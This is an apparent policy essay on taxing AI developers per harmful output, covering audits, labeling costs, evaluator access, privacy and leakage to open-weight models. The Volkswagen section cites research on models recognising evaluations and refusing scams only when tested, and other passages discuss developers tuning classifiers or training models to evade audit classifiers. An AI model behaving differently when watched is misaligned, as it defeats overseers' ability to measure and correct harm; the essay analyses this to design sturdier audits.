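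The developer and the auditor may disagree about what counts as a scam, and no margin can settle that. A developer that resolves every borderline message in its own favor may report a lower count than the auditor without lying, so a penalty for dishonesty would be hard to justify. The levy would need a way to correct such a return without alleging fraud.

Honest error also affects the case for encouraging confessions. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if every violator confesses, everyone the office later punishes for a false report is innocent. They still favor the scheme, because mistakes make audits less effective, which increases the benefit of needing fewer of them. But a tax office would have trouble explaining to a developer why it was imposing a penalty that only honest companies would pay if the system was working.

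Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters lying, because every additional check risks accusing someone honest. They also find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. In the sampling example, a $20 penalty with a 10% audit chance deters the developer exactly as much as a $4 penalty with a 50% chance. An honest developer loses the same amount to sampling error in the long run either way, but its average bill per audit is about $400,000 under the $20 penalty and about $80,000 under the $4 penalty. It would be more likely to accept the smaller bills as corrections and to fight the larger ones in court.

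## Checking the count from outside

A penalty for false returns works only as well as the audit that detects them. An auditor of harmful outputs has to reconstruct a month of traffic from the developer's records, because there is no site to visit and take a reading. If the tax office does this every month, it can bill the developer on the audit's estimate and doesn't need a return, or a penalty that might fall on an honest mistake.

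### One month's audit

During the month, the developer logs every output along with the request behind it, the time, the model version and whether the output reached the user. Every hour it sends the tax office a hash of the new records. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely. The office can't read the outputs from the hash, but if the developer later edits or deletes the record of a scam, its records will no longer match the hash.

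The hashes protect only the outputs that the developer logged. To check whether any are missing, the office could open ordinary accounts, ask for fake bank messages and look for them in the log. If the developer left out half of the scam messages its model wrote, the chance of finding all ten of ten test messages in the log would be less than one in a thousand. The office could also compare the number of logged outputs with customers' bills.

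After the month ends and the last hash arrives, the office randomly selects 1,000 flagged outputs and 59,000 others, as in the earlier sampling design. By then it is too late for the developer to alter those 60,000 records. Any record the developer can't produce counts as harmful, since otherwise it could lower its tax by losing records of harmful outputs.

People who work for the office then label the outputs without seeing the classifier's scores, and the developer can't watch them do it. Some of the outputs are examples with known labels, included to test the labelers. Two more people check everything the first labeler marks as harmful. The developer can contest a label before a panel afterwards, but it can't talk to the labelers.

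If the invented developer blocks nothing, the labels should again give an estimate of about 1 million harmful outputs, so the bill is $1 million. The office can also use the labels to calculate the classifier's error rates. The bill doesn't depend on those rates, but the office would know from a sudden change in them that the developer had altered its classifier.

Altering the classifier would no longer save the developer any money. Suppose the developer raises its threshold so that the classifier catches only 50% of scams, a change that cut the bill by 68% under a charge per flag. More scams now go unflagged, so the labelers find about 30 among the unflagged outputs instead of six. The estimate still averages 1 million, though its margin of error grows from about 10% to 18%.

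### What the labels would cost

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli put the cost of a ChatGPT label at under 0.3 cents, about a thirtieth of the cost on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A human label cost roughly 9 cents, which is $5.40 an hour if each label takes a minute. That is below the US federal minimum wage, so the table also shows a price of 50 cents per label for trained staff who cost $30 an hour.

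| | Labels a month | At 9 cents | At 50 cents | Tax raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer blocks nothing, one label per output | 60,000 | $5,400 | $30,000 | $1 million |
| Developer blocks nothing, three labels per output | 180,000 | $16,200 | $90,000 | $1 million |
| Developer blocks every flagged output, missed scams counted to within 10% | 3.8 million | $342,000 | $1.9 million | $100,000 |

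Comparing the cost of labeling with tax revenue makes labeling look cheaper than it is, because the tax only moves money while labeling uses up people's time. In the original example, the levy makes society $0.5 million a month better off. Labeling would take 6% of that gain if it cost $30,000 a month and 18% if it cost $90,000.

The office doesn't need the accuracy in the bottom row, where the labels cost at least three times what the tax raises. An estimate from a random sample is right on average whatever the sample's size, so one more scam adds $1 to the expected bill whether the office labels 6,000 outputs or 6 million. A small sample only makes the bill vary more. With 60,000 labels a month, the labelers would find about six of the missed scams, and each would add about $17,000 to the bill. Over a year they would find about 72, which puts the annual total within about 23% of the truth.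 A large developer could tolerate that error if the office billed it on a yearly average.

With $17,000 at stake on each of those labels, the developer's lawyers would probably contest every one, and the disputes could easily cost more than the labeling. Language models could label all 3.8 million outputs for about $11,000, which would leave much less money at stake on each label, but people would still have to measure the models' errors.

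### Auditors who depend on their clients

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, and a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than it cost to take the required samples, so presumably some auditors took none. To keep auditors honest, the state required them to requalify every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify them for a false report.

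*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which weren't allowed to audit plants of this kind, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

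Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report such a reading. The auditors' figures had averaged 0.3 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and the reform closed between 50% and 70% of that gap. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants.

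The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak by itself, because a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor would profit from being known as lenient if plants could still choose their auditors.

A levy on AI outputs could copy nearly all of the Gujarat audit experiment. The tax office would assign and pay the auditors, and a second team would relabel a fifth of the sample, or 12,000 outputs. Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while very few organizations have worked inside a leading AI developer, and one of them, the nonprofit METR, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could often guess its next auditor, and that auditor might be hoping for other work from the developer. But labeling fake bank messages takes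 less expertise than judging the most advanced models, so ordinary accounting or survey firms might be able to do the labeling.

The repeat check would also be less informative. A second measurement of a plant's sulfur dioxide measures the same gas in the same way, so a large and persistent gap suggests that the auditor made mistakes or lied. A second labeler who disagrees about a message may just draw the line somewhere else. If the office paid labelers for matching the checkers, the labels would be consistent, which is useful for a tax, but not necessarily correct.

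Cheating might also be harder to notice under a levy. The false readings in Gujarat stood out in the data because they clustered just below the legal limit. A levy has no such limit for false counts to cluster below, since each scam left out saves the developer $1 whatever the total.

### Instruments instead of officials

Local officials in China used to report their cities' air pollution to the central government, but in 2014 the country began replacing their figures with automatic readings. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after the day each city's monitoring became automatic. Across 654 of these comparisons, reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

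The earlier figures must have been too low, because the air had not suddenly become worse. Under-reporting was greater where the air was dirtier and where people were poorer, according to the working-paper version. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests people had protected themselves too little because they trusted the old figures.

The equivalent for AI isn't obvious. A developer's classifier is already automatic, but the company that trains it and sets its threshold has an interest in the result. The tax office could build its own classifier, seal it inside the developer's systems and have it send results straight to the office. But while an engineer can test a gas meter by passing a known volume of gas through it, the office could test its classifier only against people's labels. The count would therefore still depend on the human judgment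 that the classifier was supposed to replace.

The developer might also train its model, deliberately or not, until the only scams left are ones the office's classifier misses. The sealed classifier would therefore be more useful for choosing which outputs people should read than for calculating the bill. A factory has no comparable way to make particles that a monitor can't detect, but physical monitors still need protection from tampering. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted environmental officials who had stuffed cotton yarn into the air intakes of automatic monitors.

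### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, without tampering with the measuring instruments. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency described software in the company's diesel cars that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The pollution controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

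Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed official laboratory tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in a few diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted to the software only when regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation.

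With AI, the same thing could happen without a dishonest engineer. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. If a model refuses to write a scam because the request looks like a test, but would write the same scam for a customer, an audit that relies on test requests will undercount harmful outputs.

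Testing on ordinary roads, which exposed Volkswagen, carries over to AI better than the remedies used in Gujarat or China. The equivalent is to read a random sample of last month's real traffic. The office picks the outputs after they are produced, so neither the model nor the developer could single them out in advance. The office also sends its own requests to check whether the log is complete. These are the weak point, because a developer that could recognize the office's accounts, perhaps by their payment cards, could log those outputs faithfully and drop other people's. To prevent this, the office would have to make its accounts look like everyone else's and replace them often.

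### What outsiders can see today

Outsiders gained more access to AI developers in late 2026, but not for counting harmful outputs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in its offices with much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

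Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Similar secrecy would matter less for a levy, because tax audits are normally confidential. The developer and the tax office would both see the evidence, and so would a judge if they disagreed.

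OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Of the tasks quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's comes closest to what a levy needs, because it includes looking for misbehavior that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed. But METR will search the records of one large training run, not customers' conversations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks of access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

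Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen such arrangements and that no standards for them exist yet. A tax auditor would also want to read those messages, because they might show why the developer changed a threshold.

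The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to providing the numbers needed for a levy. It requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of accuracy and a possible rate of error. As one such measure, Meta has reported the share of automated removals that it later reversed. That figure leaves out wrongful removals that nobody challenged and harmful posts that the software missed. If users successfully appealed a tenth of the invented developer's 999,000 false alarms, its reported error rate would be about 5%, although 53% of its flags are wrong.

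Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to audit its prevalence figures, which estimate how often people see posts that break its rules. In May 2022, Meta announced that EY had found the figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly stated. Of all these arrangements, this is the closest to an audit of harmful AI outputs in ordinary use. But EY checked whether Meta had followed its own definitions and methods, and, like the plants in Gujarat, Meta paid its own auditor.

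| | What outsiders may see | What they may publish | Count of harmful outputs in ordinary use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | Its findings, with redactions that Anthropic can require | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Its assessment, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential material | No |
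| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and flagged behavior, for four months | Two reports, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts, for six weeks | Its report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings | Some findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | No |
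| Digital Services Act reports | Only what the platform publishes | Not applicable | No: errors in moderating posts |
| EY at Meta | The figures and the controls behind them | An opinion on whether the figures are fairly stated | Yes, but for social media posts |

### Reading other people's conversations

The labelers would read about one output in 17,000, usually with the request that led to it. Nearly all of this text would come from conversations with people who had nothing to do with fraud, and some would contain medical questions or business secrets. The office could remove names and addresses first, but it couldn't remove everything, because a labeler needs to see which bank a message is supposedly from and perhaps whether the user works there.

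An American court has already ordered a more intrusive disclosure. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge told the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, over 300 times as many as in the monthly sample. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. But it was a one-time order in a lawsuit, and people might object more to auditors reading some of their conversations every month.

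The results also need some privacy protection if the office publishes them. One method is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into it. A single total would lose little accuracy. Changing one label moves the estimate by up to 17,000 outputs, so at a common level of protection the noise would typically be about 24,000 outputs, less than half the ordinary sampling error. This method would not hide the original text from the labelers, who still have to read it.

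Privacy limits weaken an audit more when it has to cover several kinds of harm. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an auditor that must divide limited accuracy and follow-up work among the harms, and a developer that knows the division. The developer concentrates on preventing the harms the audit detects best. In one example, three harms are equally common, but the auditor considers one of them three times as serious as each of the others. If the auditor divides its effort evenly, about 84% of each harm remains. If it concentrates on the most serious harm, 69% of that harm and 95% of each of the others remain. Total harm, weighted by seriousness, is only 5% lower than with an even division.

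A levy on fraud alone could have the same problem with languages. If the labelers read English well and Yoruba badly, the developer would save more by preventing scams in English than in Yoruba, and Yoruba speakers would keep receiving scams.

Auditors can't check conversations that the developer hasn't kept. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some business customers terms under which the developer doesn't keep their requests or the outputs. Even without such terms, OpenAI has normally deleted monitoring logs for its business interface after 30 days, so an audit that started at the end of a month would already be losing records from the beginning of that month. The levy's rules would have to require developers to keep these records longer.

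Suppose a fifth of the invented developer's outputs go to customers whose data it doesn't keep, and those outputs include 400,000 of the million scams. If the office assumes that scams are as common in those outputs as in the rest, it will count 750,000 and underbill the developer by $250,000. The office could instead have a sealed program pick one output in 17,000 just after delivery, encrypt it so that only the office could read it, and let the developer delete everything else. That would work technically, but the developer could no longer promise a hospital or a law firm that nobody would read its data.

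### Who pays, and who writes the counting rules

Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. A nonprofit can work without the developer's money for a six-week pilot, but donations probably wouldn't cover labeling 60,000 outputs a month for every developer. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding.

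The Digital Services Act already has something like a central pool. The European Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. It bases each platform's share on its average monthly users in the EU and caps the fee at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. Platforms can't choose a more lenient supervisor. But they still choose and pay the firms that carry out the yearly audits the law requires, so the fee fixes only part of the problem that Gujarat had.

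Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court. TikTok complained, among other things, that the Commission counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the two companies' fees for 2023, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions. The method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

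The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the defect. The Commission called it purely formal and said it would adopt a delegated act and then issue new decisions.

These companies went to court over what counts as a user, for a fee of at most 0.05% of their profits. The levy would take $1 million of the hypothetical developer's $10 million in monthly revenue, and what counts as a scam is much easier to dispute than what counts as a user. The law itself, or a formal rule made under it, would have to set out the sampling method, the worked examples for labelers, the number of people who check each label and the treatment of missing records. If the tax office set these only in its own guidance, a court could cancel a year's bills even if every label was correct.

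## Harmful outputs that move beyond the count

Even a perfect audit covers only the developers that owe the levy. If one model refuses to help a thief, he can ask another. When the other model's maker pays no levy, the scam drops out of the count but still reaches its victims. Economists call this leakage, and it reduces what the levy achieves:

net reduction = reduction at charged developers − (outputs that move elsewhere × relative damage there)

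Under the $1 levy, the hypothetical developer cuts its fake bank messages from 2 million a month to 1 million. If half of the eliminated messages are instead generated on other systems, each might do 1.5 times the damage, perhaps because the operators don't ban repeat offenders. Those 500,000 messages would then do as much damage as 750,000 from the original developer, so the net benefit would equal that of avoiding 250,000 of the original messages a month. The table shows the net reduction for other cases.

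| Share that moves | Half the damage elsewhere | Same damage | 1.5 times the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 875,000 | 750,000 | 625,000 |
| 50% | 750,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 75% | 625,000 | 250,000 | −125,000 |

Prevention costs the developer $500,000 a month, so the levy leaves society worse off whenever the net reduction is below 500,000 messages. In the worked case, society loses $250,000. The right charge in that case would be 25 cents a message, which is the net damage avoided by preventing each one. The developer would then prevent 250,000 messages for $31,250, and total damage would fall by $62,500. But the tax office can't calculate this rate from its own figures, because the developer's count falls by the same amount wherever the thieves go.

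### Where the outputs can go

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, so there is no log to audit and no company to file a return. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the guardrails.

These open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two groups' scores on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months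 in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for a model released in June.

Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Its predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Even stored compactly, at four bits each, that many would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. But a user can rent a server or use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

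A lag of even two years would hardly matter for fake bank messages, since thieves wrote them before chatbots existed. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits. A developer couldn't easily remove the ability to write fake bank messages before publishing the weights, because a model that can write a real bank notice can also write a fake one. A levy might even encourage a developer to publish its weights and sell support for them, since the developer would owe nothing for outputs it never saw.

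Existing oversight has a similar gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

People who want sexual images of someone they know can also use tools built for that purpose. Fontana and colleagues cite studies of 20 popular "nudification" websites and 29 undressing apps, and another study that found many models for making deepfakes of real people on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Operators of undressing apps are unlikely to file honest returns on their own product, so a ban or a cutoff of payments is a better remedy than a levy. It is harder to study which tools scammers use, because researchers can't tell from a fake bank notice which model generated it.

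### Whether users follow

Filtering one chimney doesn't send anyone looking for another, because nobody wants the smoke. A thief does want the fake message, so if the model refuses to write it, he can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. If he rephrases, an outside audit can still count the output. Fontana and colleagues found that many abusive requests to Grok asked for small edits, such as a shorter hem or a more transparent fabric, which can look harmless individually.

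The best evidence on users going elsewhere comes from a site closure. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three other sites, using activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how many posts its deepfake section would have had without these events.

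Posts exceeded the estimate on all three sites. One site averaged 737 more posts a week, and another averaged 103 more posts a week tagged "AI-generated". On a request board at 4chan, an anonymous forum, the excess was 3,294 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, and most of the targets appeared to be private individuals such as classmates and coworkers.

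These results are strong evidence that closing a large site doesn't stop the activity, but they don't give a leakage share. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 130 a week. Unless it was much busier at the end, its displaced users can't account for most of the increase. Deepfakes may have been growing faster than other pornography that spring anyway. On the first site, posts began to pull ahead in mid-March, before either event. 4chan had also just come back from an 11-day outage. The study counted posts and requests, not the images people made.

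Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a similar pattern after the United States passed two laws against sex trafficking in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months offshore sites had significantly more advertisements and visits. Research on other online bans is more mixed, and some bans reduced activity on the sites that imposed them.

### Who should owe the charge

The levy can still cover some outputs produced outside the developer's own website. Suppose a small company builds a writing app on the hypothetical developer's model, and a user asks the app for a fake bank message. The developer trained the model, the app company deployed it, and the user requested the harmful message.

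The user is the most to blame and could easily have prevented the harm, but is also the hardest to bill. AI companies nevertheless prefer to hold users responsible. xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces, AI Forensics notes. In July 2026, while facing lawsuits over sexual images of children made with Grok, the company sued a user over such material, Techdirt reported. Some states blame the company instead. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

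Splitting the charge between the two companies would weaken it. If each owed 50 cents per scam, the developer would stop preventing scams once the next one cost more than 50 cents to prevent, and 1.5 million would remain instead of 1 million. The developer would prevent more only if the app company paid it to. A simpler rule is to charge the developer the full $1 for every scam its servers produce. The developer could then bill the app company for scams written through the app, or drop customers that attract too many thieves.

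That rule fails when the app company runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can't see those outputs. The levy would have to fall on whoever operates the model. Faivre and Cen point out that almost every company that builds on someone else's model also trains it further, so a legal definition of "developer" could cover thousands of small firms or miss many of them. An exemption for small operators would spare the tax office from auditing them all, but a large company could split itself up to qualify.

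If the invented developer passed the full cost of the levy on to its customers, its price would rise by 15%, from 1 cent to 1.15 cents per output. The increase would matter little to thieves, who leave because the model refuses them, but it might persuade a law firm or a bank to switch to an open-weight model. If many customers switched, the developer would have to absorb more of the cost itself. Their switching would do no direct harm, since their outputs were harmless, but it would shift business toward companies with less reason to prevent scams.

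### Why a border charge would miss most of it

Carbon taxes also have a leakage problem. If one country taxes a steelmaker's emissions, production can move to a country that doesn't. To limit this, the European Union has a border charge, which importers owe for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement imported since January 2026. A steelmaker selling in the European market therefore gains little from producing where carbon is untaxed.

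An output that a user generates at home does not cross a border. The weights may have entered the country once, as a free file, long before anyone used the model to write a scam. A government could try to tax the download, but one copy might be used to write a million scams and another none, and users can copy the file among themselves.

Foreign online services are easier to reach. A country could charge them for outputs delivered to its residents, because customers are less likely to move than data centers. Faivre and Cen make this argument for taxing consumption, and note that governments outside the United States already have sellers of digital services collect tax at checkout. Services can also apply different rules in different places. DW reported that X said it would block Grok's images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal. Users can get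 around this kind of block by disguising their location.

Calculating the levy requires a sample of the service's outputs, which a foreign company could refuse to supply, whereas a sales tax requires only the subscription price. The European carbon charge uses default values when an importer lacks verified figures, and the levy could do the same. If the office assumed that 0.2% of outputs were harmful, the invented developer's rate before the levy, a foreign service would owe 0.2 cents per output until it allowed an audit. This might work on a company that takes payments from residents, but not on a free, anonymous website or a thief abroad who uses a foreign model to write to victims at home.

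### What happened after X restricted Grok

Leakage is a smaller problem if people produce harmful outputs mainly because it is easy. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok offered the service on X. But Conger and colleagues report that Grok's output rose from 311,762 images in nine days to 4.4 million in the next nine, after Elon Musk drew attention to the feature. Not all of those images were abusive, but most of the people asking for sexualized ones probably hadn't been making them elsewhere a week earlier. People who use a tool because it is at hand may give up when it stops working rather than look for another.

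In early January X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in late December to under 10% by January 13–14. Other public sites could hardly have made up for the drop. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at the peak of its popularity in 2023, far fewer than the sexualized images that Grok had posted in nine days.

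Some of the harmful output may have moved to private use. The restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own app and website, where, AI Forensics reports, people were making far more explicit images and videos than on X. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. The EU's Digital Services Act covers X but not the separate Grok site. A levy on everything the developer's model produces would cover both, so harmful outputs moving from one to the other wouldn't lower the bill.

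Whether such a move increases total harm depends on how much damage the new images do compared with the ones they replace. An image that stays on one person's phone probably hurts its subject less than one posted under her own photograph. If it does half the damage, total harm falls by half even if every user moves. If the private images are explicit enough to do 1.5 times the damage, total harm rises once more than two-thirds of users move.

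Fontana and colleagues' data from February and March allow a rough guess at how many users would switch to other tools. Of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases, 170 had made more than one abusive request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. Suppose a complete block led all of these repeat users to switch while the rest gave up. Harm would fall by 44% if each case did the same damage on the other tools, and by 16% if it did 1.5 times as much. The true leakage could be higher, because the data cover only a sample of conversations, so some people who appear once may have made many requests.

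The restrictions don't fully explain the fall in January, since a craze that began with a celebrity's posts would have faded somewhat anyway. X was also under more pressure than a levy would have applied. At $1 per image, a levy would have come to about $3 million on even the broadest count of the surge. SpaceX later put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, Clubic reported.

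## Other things to charge for when the count cannot be trusted

A count of harmful outputs can go wrong in the classifier, the tax return or the audit, and it misses outputs that move to systems nobody audits. A legislature that doesn't trust the count could charge for something else. It would then have to ask whether the company that pays can change the measure without changing the harm, whether the charge falls when the harm falls, and what the scheme costs to run.

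### Tokens and other measures of volume

The easiest thing to charge for is how much a model produces. AI companies already track tokens to bill their customers, as Representative Greg Casar noted in an op-ed for The American Prospect. Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced on August 6, would make large AI companies pay 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever is higher, and both rates would rise with unemployment once it passes 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company that deployed an open-weight model to cut workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

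The invented developer takes in $10 million a month. If its tokens are worth the same amount, it would owe $300,000, the higher of the two figures, whether its model wrote 2 million scams or none. Refusing to write a scam would save it at most 0.03 cents in tax, compared with $1 under the levy. PRIA's bill-tracker summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes the first figure as a percentage of the market value of tokens processed. If that included the tokens a second model reads when it checks outputs for fraud, each check would increase the tax, which might discourage safety work a little.

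Casar's bill aims to pay for public jobs, so none of this is a fault in it, but it matters if a government adopts a volume tax as a substitute for a tax on harm. In *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax*, Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001) compared taxing a product with taxing the pollution from making it. A tax on pollution leads firms to pollute less per unit of product, and it raises the product's price, so people buy less of it. A tax on the product has only the second effect. With plausible numbers in their model, introducing a small tax on the product brings less than half the gain of introducing a small tax on the pollution. The gap widens when firms have more ways to produce cleanly.

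AI developers have many ways to reduce harm without selling fewer harmless outputs. They can, for example, retrain a model to refuse scams and still sell as many recipes. Suppose the government charges the invented developer 0.2 cents per output, the average damage before any levy, and the developer raises its price from 1 cent to 1.2 cents. If all customers, including thieves, then buy 20% less, scams fall by 400,000 a month, which avoids $400,000 of damage. But honest customers also give up about 200 million outputs that were worth slightly more to them than they cost to produce, a loss of about $200,000. Society gains $200,000 a month, compared with $500,000 under the levy on harmful outputs.

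Even that is optimistic, because a thief who expects to make money from a message won't be put off by a fifth of a cent. If no thieves leave, the tax does no good and honest customers still lose about $200,000.

Gasoline taxes are an informative comparison because the people who do the most damage respond to them. Two cars can burn the same amount of gasoline and emit very different amounts of pollution. In *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2018) found that the best possible uniform gasoline tax removes less than a third of the economic loss from exhaust pollution. An earlier version, Knittel and Sandler's *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, reports that drivers of dirtier vehicles cut their mileage more when fuel prices rise, which made the health benefits of a given tax about 90% larger than they would otherwise have been.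 The gasoline tax performed poorly even with this advantage, and a token tax would probably lack it because the people who do the most damage would respond less than others.

The best argument for a volume tax is that it is cheap and hard to dodge. Fullerton and colleagues left the cost of measuring pollution out of their model. Macho-Stadler (2006), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggests taxing inputs or products when a pollutant is very hard to observe. A tax on tokens could also pay for the audits that a better tax needs.

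### A high default that developers can disprove

A government can also assume the worst about a company and let it prove otherwise. Sweden has done this with nitrogen oxides, which form in boilers and contribute to acid rain and lung disease. The amount depends on both the fuel and how the boiler burns it, so an inspector can't calculate it from fuel receipts. Since 1992, operators of large boilers have paid a charge on each kilogram they emit. The charge was 40 kronor until 2008, when it rose to 50.

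Under Sweden's *Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990), an operator with an approved, continuously running meter pays for the nitrogen oxides the meter records. An operator without one pays as if it had emitted 0.25 grams for each megajoule of fuel, over five times the 2016 average of 0.047 grams that the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency calculated from operators' returns. If a meter breaks down, the operator can pay for one and a half times the emissions measured under similar conditions, for up to 1,440 hours a year.

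Meters cost each plant 140,000 to 193,000 kronor a year in the 1990s, according to *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010). But a boiler that burns 25 gigawatt-hours of fuel a year, roughly the smallest size the charge now covers, would owe about 1.1 million kronor at the default rate and 210,000 kronor at the 2016 average, so its operator has a strong financial reason to buy the meter. Such schemes shift the burden of proof to the polluter to reduce the regulator's costs, as Sterner and Höglund (2000) explain in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*.

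The government keeps almost none of the money. It returns the revenue to the same operators in proportion to the useful energy they produce, so each operator pays or receives the difference:

net payment = 50 kronor × kilograms emitted − refund per megawatt-hour × megawatt-hours produced

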